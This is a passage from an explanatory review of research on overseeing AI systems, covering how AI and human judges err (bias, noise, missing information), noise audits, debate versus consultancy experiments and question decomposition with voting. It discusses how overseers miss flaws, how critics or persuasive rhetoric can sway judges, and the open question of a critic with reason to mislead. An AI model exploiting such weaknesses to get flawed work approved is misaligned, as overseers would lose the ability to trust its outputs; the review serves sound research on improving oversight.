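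The effect of length is harder to isolate because longer answers may also differ in quality. In the same study, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which suggests that they had little preference for long answers. A cleaner test would be to pad an answer without changing its content and check whether the verdict changes.

A researcher can measure missing information by showing the same judge the same output with and without a piece of evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an AI system that was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, so the miss probably wasn't noise. When the judge also saw the passages,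 it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

Three judges assessed a larger set of claims labelled as supported or unsupported by a source. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their success rates on supported and unsupported claims, was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Guessing would give 50%. The best judge without the source scored about 19 percentage points below the worst judge with it, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

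Kumar and colleagues also gave a judge a plausible but wrong document of the same length. The judge's false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, so the real source helped because of its content, not its length. The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, had written down 83 predictions in advance. Only 32 of the 81 they tested met their numerical targets, so their measurements deserve more trust than the theory behind them.

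### Noise between judges

Organisations can use a noise audit to measure how much their judges disagree. In the audit, several judges independently assess the same cases. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who developed the method, divide the disagreement into level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. An invented example shows how these differ. Two judges each score a proof and a piece of code out of 100, then score both again after they have forgotten their first scores.

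| Judge | Proof, first time | Proof, second time | Code, first time | Code, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 74 | 62 | 58 |
| B | 52 | 48 | 60 | 64 |

Judge A gives 66 points on average and Judge B gives 56, and this difference in general severity is level noise. Judge A also prefers the proof while Judge B prefers the code, which is pattern noise. The four-point changes when the same judge scores the same work again are occasion noise. Both pieces of work average 61. The variance of the scores around that average is 65, of which 25 comes from level noise, 36 from pattern noise and 4 from occasion noise.

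All the scores could still be too high. If both pieces deserve 51 points, the judges overrate them by 10 on average, and the mean squared error is 10² + 65 = 165. The audit can't reveal those 10 points because it compares the judges only with each other. Arbuzov makes the general point that when two judges assess the same case, any error they share cancels out of the difference between their scores.

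If a developer picks one of the two judges to assess every later output, the level and pattern noise between the judges becomes that judge's bias, and only the occasion noise remains as noise. With Judge A, proofs will score 21 points too high on average and code 9 points too high. The mean squared error is 265 with Judge A and 65 with Judge B. The average of the two is still 165, but the developer picks only once, so that choice affects every later score. The same happens when a company uses one AI judge for millions of verdicts.

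The BIN model would classify Judge A's errors slightly differently. If a researcher fitted it to Judge A's scores alone, the general generosity would count as bias. The extra generosity towards proofs would count as noise if proofs were no more likely to be correct than code. Because Judge A would repeat that preference exactly when scoring the same outputs again, repetition measures only part of what the BIN model calls noise. A noise figure means little unless the researcher states which judges and cases it covers.

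Arbuzov describes a design that separates all of these errors by having several judges repeatedly score items whose correct scores the researcher knows. The spread of one judge's scores for the same item is that judge's noise. The difference between the average of those scores and the correct score is the judge's bias on that item, and comparing these biases across judges shows how much of the error the judges share.

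Researchers can measure how much the choice of judges matters even without known answers. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent a set of papers to two separate committees. One committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the other accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021. Agreement between committees is harder to interpret than disagreement, because two committees with the same bias also agree.

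### How much of the variation comes from the judge?

Several studies from 2026 extend the noise audit to AI judges, mostly with a method from educational testing called generalizability theory. It divides the variance in a set of scores among the factors the experiment varied. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to AI ratings of language learners' replies. Consistent differences between the replies are the signal. The rest of the variance comes from the wording of the prompt, the rating model, and combinations of reply, prompt and model, such as one model scoring one reply unusually low.

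The theory also distinguishes errors that change the ranking of outputs from errors that move all the scores up or down together. A uniformly harsh judge still ranks outputs correctly, so the harshness has little effect on a leaderboard. But the same judge will reject too many outputs if they have to reach a fixed pass mark, as they usually do in oversight.

Stable differences between AI judges tend to be larger than the differences between one judge's repeated scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for AI in public administration, compared three judges and ran one of them ten times. Scores for the same output had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.22 across judges but about 0.05 across the repeated runs. Part of the variation across judges was level noise. On one measure, Mistral Large 3's scores averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o mini's averaged 0.823.

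*CyclicJudge* (2026) estimated the variance components for five models' answers to MT-Bench questions and attributed between 18% and 29% of the variance in single scores to differences in the judges' general severity. This share matters more than its size suggests because adding questions to a test averages out the differences between questions but not the judge's severity.

A judge can also favour one AI system over another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that this error shrinks only with more judges, not with more questions. It also explains that a study needs repeated runs of each item to distinguish a judge's lasting reaction to a particular answer from random fluctuation, so the researchers used three.

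Some published reliability figures don't measure the judge. If one judge scores a set of answers once with one prompt, the scores vary only because the answers and the scoring criteria do. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that KR-20, a common measure of internal consistency, can be high on such data because of which answers the judge scored. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes first checking that a judge's scores stay consistent when the prompt changes, and comparing the judge with people only if they do.

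Scores also vary because an AI system can answer the same question differently each time. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), researchers asked each AI system the same questions three times and had judges score each set of answers three times. The systems' answers varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as the judges' scores for the same answers. A researcher who generated a fresh answer for every repeat would attribute much of the system's inconsistency to the judge.

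These studies measure noise in detail but provide little evidence about information. In generalizability theory, anything that consistently separates one output from another counts as signal. If every judge prefers confident wording, their shared preference will look like information about quality until someone compares the scores with ground truth.

### Did the overseer find the real flaw?

If the ground truth includes the error's location, a researcher can check whether an overseer who rejected a wrong output found the real flaw. Chen and colleagues checked this in the restaurant experiment, where in 98% of correct rejections the overseer named the requirement that the recommendation had broken.

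Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws to make the same check possible on harder material. It consists of five datasets:

- 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance, where a language model inserted an error into an expert's solution and the researchers checked the result
- 319 medical exam questions, chosen so that GPT-4 got about 80% of them wrong, with comments by two clinicians on each of its answers
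- 452 AI-written arguments about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban (an invented language), in which at least two experts reviewed every sentence
- 191 very difficult science questions with flawed solutions that specialists, mostly with PhDs, reviewed and usually rewrote to fool non-experts, marking the first wrong step
- 648 programming problems, half of them with a bug that tests had confirmed

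Checking only the verdict can miss flaws in the reasoning behind it. In the programming data, each problem came with an AI-written explanation that reached the right verdict on the code. Expert programmers found something wrong with the explanation, such as a logical inconsistency or a factual error, in 323 of the 648 cases.

Even expert labels contain errors. The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, yet on 97 of the 319 questions neither clinician chose the official answer, and the researchers excluded those questions from their main results. For about a fifth of the sentences in the surgical arguments, one reviewer objected and the other did not. A wrong label makes a correct judgment count as a mistake, so if one label in ten is wrong, a perfect overseer will score only 90%.

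The labellers' thresholds can also shift. For the later medical questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model was usually wrong. One clinician agreed with the model on 69% of the earlier questions and 58% of the later ones. The questions were different, so the warning may not have caused the drop, and the other clinicians as a group showed no such change.

### Unable to see the evidence, or ignoring it?

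An overseer who has the evidence may still miss a flaw, either because she can't make out what it shows or because she pays no attention to it. Both count as missing information in the BIN model, but they need different remedies. A clearer image or a more capable judge might help with the first, while the second needs different instructions or training.

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) studied the problem in AI judges that look at images. A common test starts with a chart and a piece of reasoning that misreads it, for example by giving a bar's value as 40 when it is 30. The researcher then edits the chart so that the bar really is 40. A judge that uses the chart should change its verdict. The score is how often the verdict changes after this edit, minus how often it changes after a harmless re-encoding of the image.

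A judge with a low score may be ignoring the chart or may have failed to notice the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore added a test on the original chart, in which the judge scores one piece of reasoning based on a correct reading of the chart and another based on a misreading. The wording doesn't reveal which is correct, so a judge who doesn't use the chart will prefer the correct one at most half the time, and one who does clearly better must be using it.

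On one set of science questions, Llama 3.2 Vision scored 0 on the editing test but preferred the correct reasoning every time. Someone who ran only the editing test would have concluded that it was blind to the image. But that set had only 22 items, and the model did no better than chance on average across all four sets. The nine judges in the study nearly always scored lower on the editing test than on the preference test, so the editing test alone tends to make judges look worse than they are.

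If a judge fails both tests, the reason is still unclear. Asking it directly what the chart shows can help. A judge that reads the bar correctly and still accepts the false statement is ignoring evidence it can see.

### Where the measurements break down

The experiments above work best on tasks with known answers, but overseers need the most help on tasks without them. On those tasks, a researcher can still repeat questions, swap the order of answers and compare judges. These tests reveal noise and some specific biases. They can't reveal that all the judges share a general lean towards approval, or that they all lack some relevant evidence.

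Researchers get around this by testing on problems that experts can solve and the overseer can't, an approach called sandwiching, or by planting errors in work they know to be correct. Results from either method may not carry over to real oversight. A planted error may be easier to find than one the system makes on its own, and the order-swapping results show that judges' biases can change with the difficulty of the task.

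The BIN model also treats all the judges in a group as interchangeable. This is only roughly true of a crowd of forecasters, and it is a poor assumption for a panel of three different AI models, which differ consistently in severity and preferences. A researcher can instead fit the BIN model to one judge's repeated answers, as Turtel and colleagues did with their forecasting models. But the result describes only that judge, so the developer has to repeat the measurement whenever a new version replaces it.

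Finally, the model assumes that cases are independent. Satopää and colleagues checked this for the tournament and found that forecasts for different events were only weakly correlated (0.12 on average). Outputs from a single AI system may be much more strongly correlated. If a coding agent misunderstands a library, it may make the same mistake in dozens of changes, and a reviewer who misses it once will probably miss it every time. If the errors on 100 outputs all correlate with each other at 0.2, their average is only about as informative as the average of five independent errors.

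When many verdicts cover only a few tasks, counting each verdict as separate evidence also makes the difference between two protocols look more certain than it is. Chen and colleagues analysed 4,551 verdicts on only 19 tasks, so they calculated their margins of error by task rather than by verdict.

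## Does debate supply missing information or correct the judge's bias?

Debate could supply information the judge lacks, because an opponent may point out evidence such as an input on which a program fails. It could also correct a bias towards approval, because hearing an objection may make the judge more sceptical of answers she would otherwise accept.

The error rates can help distinguish these effects. As with the code reviewers, greater scepticism alone would make judges reject more answers, both wrong and correct, whereas better evidence or lower noise can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Without BIN estimates for debate, most conclusions about the three components are inferences from error rates and from what the judges could see.

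### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. The debaters could read a story, while the judge saw only a question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters quoted. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions. Kenton and colleagues recount that in the first attempts, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue for the answers in one or two turns, and the judges' accuracy didn't significantly improve.

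*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported more success with longer debates between skilled people. Most of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including 250 characters of verified quotes, and the judge decided when to stop. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which one person argued for a randomly chosen answer.

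The judges began with almost no opinion for a debate to correct. In 91% of the debates, they initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance, so the improvement must have come mostly from information about the story. Michael and colleagues also measured how far each round moved the judge's stated probability towards the right answer, on a scale where going from 50% to certainty counts as one bit. Debates averaged 0.09 bits per round and consultancies 0.01. This measure isn't the BIN model's information component, since less bias or noise would raise it too.

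Debate helped because of which passages the judge saw, even though debaters revealed less of the story than consultants did (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). In 13 of the 25 wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. Without those 13 verdicts, the error rate for consultancy would have been about 13%, slightly below the 16% for debate. Some of the 13 also had other causes, but missing evidence is enough to explain the whole difference in error rates.

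Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the experiment with AI debaters. People who saw only the question got 60% right, compared with 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. AI judges got 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions, and an AI judge that could read the whole story got 92.5%. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between AI judges that saw only the question and one that could read the story, while consultancy closed less than 15%.

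When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several candidate arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. A debater with the wrong answer faces an opponent who can quote the passage that disproves it, while a consultant has no opponent.

### When nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks with and without a text hidden from the judge. When an article was hidden, AI judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy or on their own. The exception was the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, which did no better after a debate than on its own. All the judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

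When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over a judge working alone. Among the judges, GPT-3.5 improved slightly with debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change. Gemma 7B did worse, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself. These models are now several generations old.

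The contrast suggests that much of the benefit in the earlier experiments came from showing judges passages they couldn't look up. An overseer who can read the source should therefore do so. Debate is more useful when the source is too long to read or when finding the flaw takes more skill than the overseer has.

Comparing debate with consultancy also makes debate look better than it is. A consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time can leave the judge worse off than with no help, so a protocol can beat consultancy just by misleading the judge less.

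Kenton and colleagues looked at cases where the AI system argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. In debate, where the system faced an opponent, they accepted far fewer of the wrong answers, but also somewhat fewer of the right ones. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judges, their overall accuracy was about the same as in consultancy or lower. Debate therefore looks more like a correction for bias than a source of missing information, though the study didn't separate the two.

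### Five pairs of models on code and logic

A more recent study, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), used stronger models and a fairer form of consultancy. A model called the proposer solved a problem and argued for its solution. In debate, a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, while in consultancy the proposer argued alone. No model had to defend an answer it would have rejected, and the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

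The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model served as proposer and critic, and the weaker one as judge.

The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, which prevents a judge from scoring well just by approving everything. It starts with an F1 score for each kind of answer, correct and wrong:

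F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for wrong answers combines precision, the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The F1 score for correct answers uses approvals in the same way. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 70%, and its F1 score for correct answers is 0.82. But its F1 score for wrong answers is 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

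The table compares debate with consultancy. The error rates are shares of all verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% to 8.7% | 3.5% to 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 18.3% to 8.3% | 0.8% to 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 27.7% to 18.5% | 2.5% to 0.8% |
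| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% to 13.5% | 4.6% to 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% to 14.9% | 10.3% to 7.5% |

Debate helped in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. In those three, false approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all answers, while false rejections stayed roughly flat. The published figures imply a larger fall in the share of wrong answers that the judge approved, from about 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen pair, from 49% to 22% for Gemini and from 70% to 47% for Opus.

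The size of the gain depends on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues originally instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself. When they removed these and similar instructions for the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 with consultancy but only from 0.83 to 0.85 with debate. The gain from debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and the researchers consider the lower figure more reliable. Across the three successful pairs, the gains therefore range from about 7 to 16 points.

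Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairs, when the judge saw only the proposed answer and this critique, it reached the same verdict as after a full debate 94–99% of the time, with about half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. In Michael and colleagues' debates, however, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before the debaters could answer each other.

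### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues found that in all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, or better by less than one point of macro-F1, so it had little to add.

In one successful case, the task was to build a tree (a branching structure of linked points) with certain totals. The judge tested a faulty program mainly on the examples in the problem statement and approved it. The critic then pointed out that the program accepted totals that no tree can have. The judge worked out the smallest possible total itself, built a test that neither debater had used, and found the error.

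In one unsuccessful case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program handled zero through a special rule that wasn't in the code, then approved the program with 99% confidence. This still counts as missing information, even though the judge had the evidence and didn't use it.

To see how common such behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. In the successful pairs, judges checked in 78–100% of these cases. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one, and the smallest Qwen judge fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one. For these two judges, the critic seems to have replaced checking when it should have prompted it. No person verified Claude Opus's labels,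 though the differences for gpt-oss are too large to be sampling error.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both unsuccessful pairs had a weak critic and a judge that checked less, so the results can't show which problem mattered more. The results rule out a benefit from debate larger than about 3 to 5 points in those two pairs, but not a smaller one.

A further test with the larger Qwen pair supports the view that debate supplies missing information. The researchers kept the arguments the same but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model, which was also the proposer and critic. Macro-F1 with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while with debate it stayed at about 0.84. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points, and with the simpler instructions it was no longer statistically significant. The stronger judge could apparently find on its own much of the information that the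 critic had given the weaker one.

More argument from the proposer's side did not substitute for a critic. When the researchers added a second consultant that independently solved the same problem and defended its own answer, the larger Qwen judge didn't significantly improve and the smallest one got worse.

In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have done about as well by accepting the critic's opinion without a judge. The judge's checking matters most when the critic may be dishonest. But the critic in this study was free to agree or disagree, so the results don't show how well the judges would cope with a critic that had a reason to mislead them.

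Faulty ground truth can also distort comparisons of debate with other protocols. Elasky and Nakasako ran an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, in which judges had a false approval rate of 90% with debate and 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced the difference to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and an AI review later flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. Some apparent false approvals were therefore correct verdicts on programs that the tests had wrongly failed.

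### Fewer false approvals, but less bias?

For the larger Qwen pair, a stricter judge cannot fully explain the drop in false approvals under debate. The judge rejected about 39% of wrong answers with consultancy and 67% with debate, while rejecting 5% of correct answers in both cases. Under the signal detection formula, a judge that reached 67% through strictness alone would have rejected about 17% of correct answers. The judge's sensitivity, d′, rose from about 1.4 to 2.1, which requires better information or less noise.

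The judge also leaned less towards approval with debate than with consultancy. It approved 79% of answers with debate and 86% with consultancy, when 74% were correct. Debate could have had this effect without correcting any bias. When most answers are correct, even an unbiased judge with little information approves too many, and better information reduces this excess.

The Opus 4.5 judge provides a clearer test because it already rejected too many solutions before a critic was involved. When it saw only the proposed solutions to the logic puzzles, it rejected 25 of the 72 correct ones. It could solve only 29% of the puzzles itself, and it tended to reject correct answers that it couldn't work out. A critic that only made judges more sceptical would have made this one worse.

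The opposite happened when the Opus judge saw one critique. It rejected only 1 of the 72 correct solutions, while its approvals of wrong ones rose slightly, from 19 to 23 out of 47. Its d′ rose from about 0.6 to 2.2. The second figure is imprecise because it depends on a single false rejection, but even three would give a d′ of about 1.8. Critics moved the Qwen judge towards rejection and the Opus judge towards approval, but they made both better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, as better information would.

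With the critic, however, the Opus judge approved 79% of solutions when only 61% were correct. The critic had also agreed with 79%, so the judge seems to have adopted the critic's bias towards approval along with its information. Critics in all five pairs missed real flaws more often than they invented false ones, so a judge that follows its critic will tend to approve too many solutions.

The error that debate seems to fix also depends on the baseline. The proposer's own explanation (consultancy) cut the Opus judge's false rejections from 25 to 3 but raised its false approvals from 19 to 33. A full debate brought the false approvals back down to 22. Debate therefore seems to prevent false approvals when compared with consultancy, but its main effect compared with the judge working alone was to prevent false rejections.

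### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues point out that their judges had no strong views about the stories, so the study couldn't show whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to test this.

The experiment covered ten scientific and technological developments, and each participant answered questions about one. Participants assigned to supersonic aircraft, for example, first said whether people had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements, one that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the other that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated these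 two statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and the participants chose again.

The researchers aimed for equal numbers of judges with correct and mistaken general beliefs. If nearly all the judges had started out mistaken, any protocol that changed their minds would have looked useful. Including both kinds also let the researchers count how often a debate led a judge to abandon a correct answer.

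They ran the same test on AI judges by instructing a model to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief. The table shows the accuracy of people and one AI judge on the specific statements, before and after the arguments.

| Judge and protocol | Correct general belief | Mistaken general belief | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 62% to 70% | 20% to 44% | 41% to 58% |
| People, consultancy | 60% to 58% | 38% to 34% | 51% to 49% |
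| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91% to 93% | 13% to 8% | 52% to 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92% to 75% | 11% to 21% | 52% to 48% |

Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Consultancy changed more minds without improving accuracy. Of the 80 people in the consultancy group, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, yet the group's average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

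The pattern suggests that debate both informed people and weakened the influence of their starting beliefs. Accuracy rose among people who started with correct beliefs as well as those who started with mistaken ones. If debate had only made people doubt their beliefs, the first group would have become less accurate. The gap between the groups also narrowed, from 42 percentage points to 26. Starting beliefs still mattered a good deal, since people with mistaken ones remained below 50% accuracy. This interpretation is based on group averages, and neither group's improvement was statistically significant on its own.

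A mistaken general belief is a bias in any one person, because it predicts which specific answers she will get wrong. In a balanced group, however, much of the effect of these beliefs would count as noise under the BIN model, as other lasting differences between people do.

The true gain is probably smaller than 16 points. The debate group happened to start at 41% and the consultancy group at 51%, and people who are partly guessing tend to drift back towards 50% when they answer again. The difference between the final scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, could also be due to chance. In two more groups, people read debates individually before joining panels, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is still a worthwhile improvement after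 a few hundred words of argument.

These beliefs were also not very firm. The researchers deliberately chose topics unfamiliar to most people, and average confidence before the debate was only 58%. Correcting a vague impression about supersonic flight may be much easier than correcting a view someone has defended for years. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

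*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* by Rahman and colleagues (2025) covers more contentious topics. According to Carro and colleagues, it also divided human and AI judges by their starting beliefs, but the claims concerned COVID-19 and climate change. Debate again outperformed consultancy, although people gained less than in the newer study. Firmer beliefs may explain the smaller gain, but Rahman and colleagues' participants also started out more accurate, so they had less room to improve.

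### Does the correction carry over to related questions?

Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate on one question helps people answer another. They had 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then choose between a different pair on the same general topic. For example, someone who had read about the American ban on supersonic flights might have to judge whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

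These people answered 50.6% of the first questions correctly before the debate and 58.4% of the new questions correctly afterwards. The researchers conclude that the benefit transfers to new questions, partly because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% scored by people who answered the same question twice. But 58.4% wasn't significantly above chance, and the plausible range for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points. The new questions may also have been easier, which can't be ruled out because no comparison group answered them without reading a debate.

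Some transfer would be unsurprising in this design, because the researchers required each debater to argue in line with a general position, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had existed. A reader who accepted that point would also have useful information about the crash. Even a clear result would therefore show that people can apply a fact to a related question, not that debate had made them less biased in general.

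### Why AI judges gained less

Debate barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy and moved its judgments slightly further towards whichever belief the researchers had assigned. Consultancy weakened the influence of that belief but provided no net information, and the judge lost more correct answers than it gained.

Results for other AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Among judges with assigned beliefs, GPT-4o improved from 54% to 61% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60%, both significantly, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that wasn't quite significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

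Carro and colleagues suggest that most of the AI judges already knew the facts from their training. Without assigned beliefs, the five larger models started at 85–93% accuracy, so they had little information to gain. The assigned beliefs are also a questionable stand-in for real ones. The judge had instructions to answer from a given perspective but to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept its wrong answer may simply have been following the first instruction.

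The gap in ability between debater and judge may matter too. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate either didn't help the weakest judge or made it perform worse, and the judge that was as capable as the debaters also did worse with debate. Carro and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their AI judges and suggest that debate works best when the gap is moderate, so that the judge can follow the arguments but couldn't have come up with them. This remains a hypothesis, because they didn't vary the gap deliberately and people differ from AI models in more than ability.

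### The verdict on each component

The evidence is strongest that debate supplies missing information. Debate helps most when one side has or can find evidence that the judge lacks, and it helps less when the judge can get that evidence another way. This pattern holds in experiments that hide a story from the judge, and it fits the experiment in which a stronger judge replaced a weaker one. Debate stops helping when the critic knows no more than the judge or when the judge doesn't check the critic's claims.

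Whether debate corrects a judge's bias depends on where the bias comes from. An opponent counteracts the lean towards approval that one-sided advocacy creates. Debate also seems to weaken people's vague prior beliefs, but it doesn't do so consistently for AI judges, and a critic can pass on its own bias. Judges can also favour an argument for how it sounds. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which rhetorical style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it. The experiment used only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one AI judge. Such a style would bias judges towards approval if the system proposing the answers always used it, but its effect would mostly be noise if either side might use it.

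Researchers have rarely measured noise in debates, and none of these studies set out to measure how often a judge changes its verdict when it rereads the same debate. Kenton and colleagues came closest when they ran each debate twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. Using both orders slightly reduced the variance of the results but left the judges' average preference for one position unchanged. That preference was often stronger in debates than in the other protocols, so debate may increase this bias.

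The other evidence on noise is indirect. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairs, verdicts after a full debate and after a single critique agreed 94–99% of the time, which suggests that the judges were fairly consistent once they had a critic. There is no similar figure for consultancy, so this agreement doesn't show that the critic made them more consistent. Michael and colleagues found that judges' stated probabilities were off by an average of 11 percentage points after debates and 17 after consultancies. Some of that miscalibration would count as noise under the BIN model, which classifies overconfidence as noise.

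Consultancy probably adds noise. When the researchers choose the consultant's side at random, a judge who follows the consultant gives verdicts that vary for reasons unrelated to the truth. The people in Carro and colleagues' consultancy group fit this description, since they switched answers in both directions about equally often. Debate avoids this problem by always presenting both sides, so it is probably less noisy. It is still unknown whether debate is less noisy than a judge working alone.

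## What happens to the three errors when a question is broken into parts?

In the debate experiments above, the judge had to reach a verdict on the whole answer. Decomposition replaces that verdict with many smaller ones. It should reduce missing information, because each part is small enough for the judge to examine properly, but each extra verdict is another chance to make a mistake.

### A tree of smaller questions

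In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person answers a hard question by splitting it up and having AI assistants answer the parts. A model learns to imitate the combined result and then serves as the assistant for harder questions. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, AI systems help a person evaluate another system's work. People have already trained these helpers the same way on easier tasks. In recursive debate, one debater splits its claim into subclaims, the debaters pursue one of them, and the process repeats.

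Each method produces a tree with the original question at the top. The answers at each level support the level above. The questions at the bottom, called leaves, are simple enough for a person or an AI judge to answer directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. One AI system writes a large code change, and a second claims that one of the functions returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the product runs a different version. The judge now only has to check which version is installed.

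A debate like this follows a single path down the tree. If every question splits in two, a tree with 20 levels has about a million leaves, but the debate reaches one of them after 20 choices. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this shortcut is necessary because an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long for the system to write out. The shortcut works only if somebody knows which path leads to the flaw.

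### How small errors add up

Suppose an answer is correct only if all 20 of its parts are correct, and a judge gets each part wrong 2% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of making at least one.

Requiring every part to pass also turns her noise into a bias towards rejection. She would reject 33% of correct answers but approve only about 1.4% of answers with one bad part, since she would have to miss the bad part and pass the other 19. If she allowed one failed part, she would reject only 6% of correct answers but approve 69% of answers with one bad part.

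Voting is a better remedy for noise. If three independent judges assess each part and each is wrong 2% of the time, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ of the time, or about 0.12%. The chance of at least one mistake in 20 parts then falls from 33% to about 2.3%. But if all three judges misjudge the same parts, the majority is still wrong 2% of the time, and the chance of at least one mistake stays at 33%.

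Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far voting can go when errors are nearly independent. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave the model the strategy and made a separate call to it for each move. They repeated each call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance of getting all s moves right is

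(1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If a model gets one move in a thousand wrong and there is no voting, its chance of completing a million moves without an error is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The researchers used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and it made no errors.

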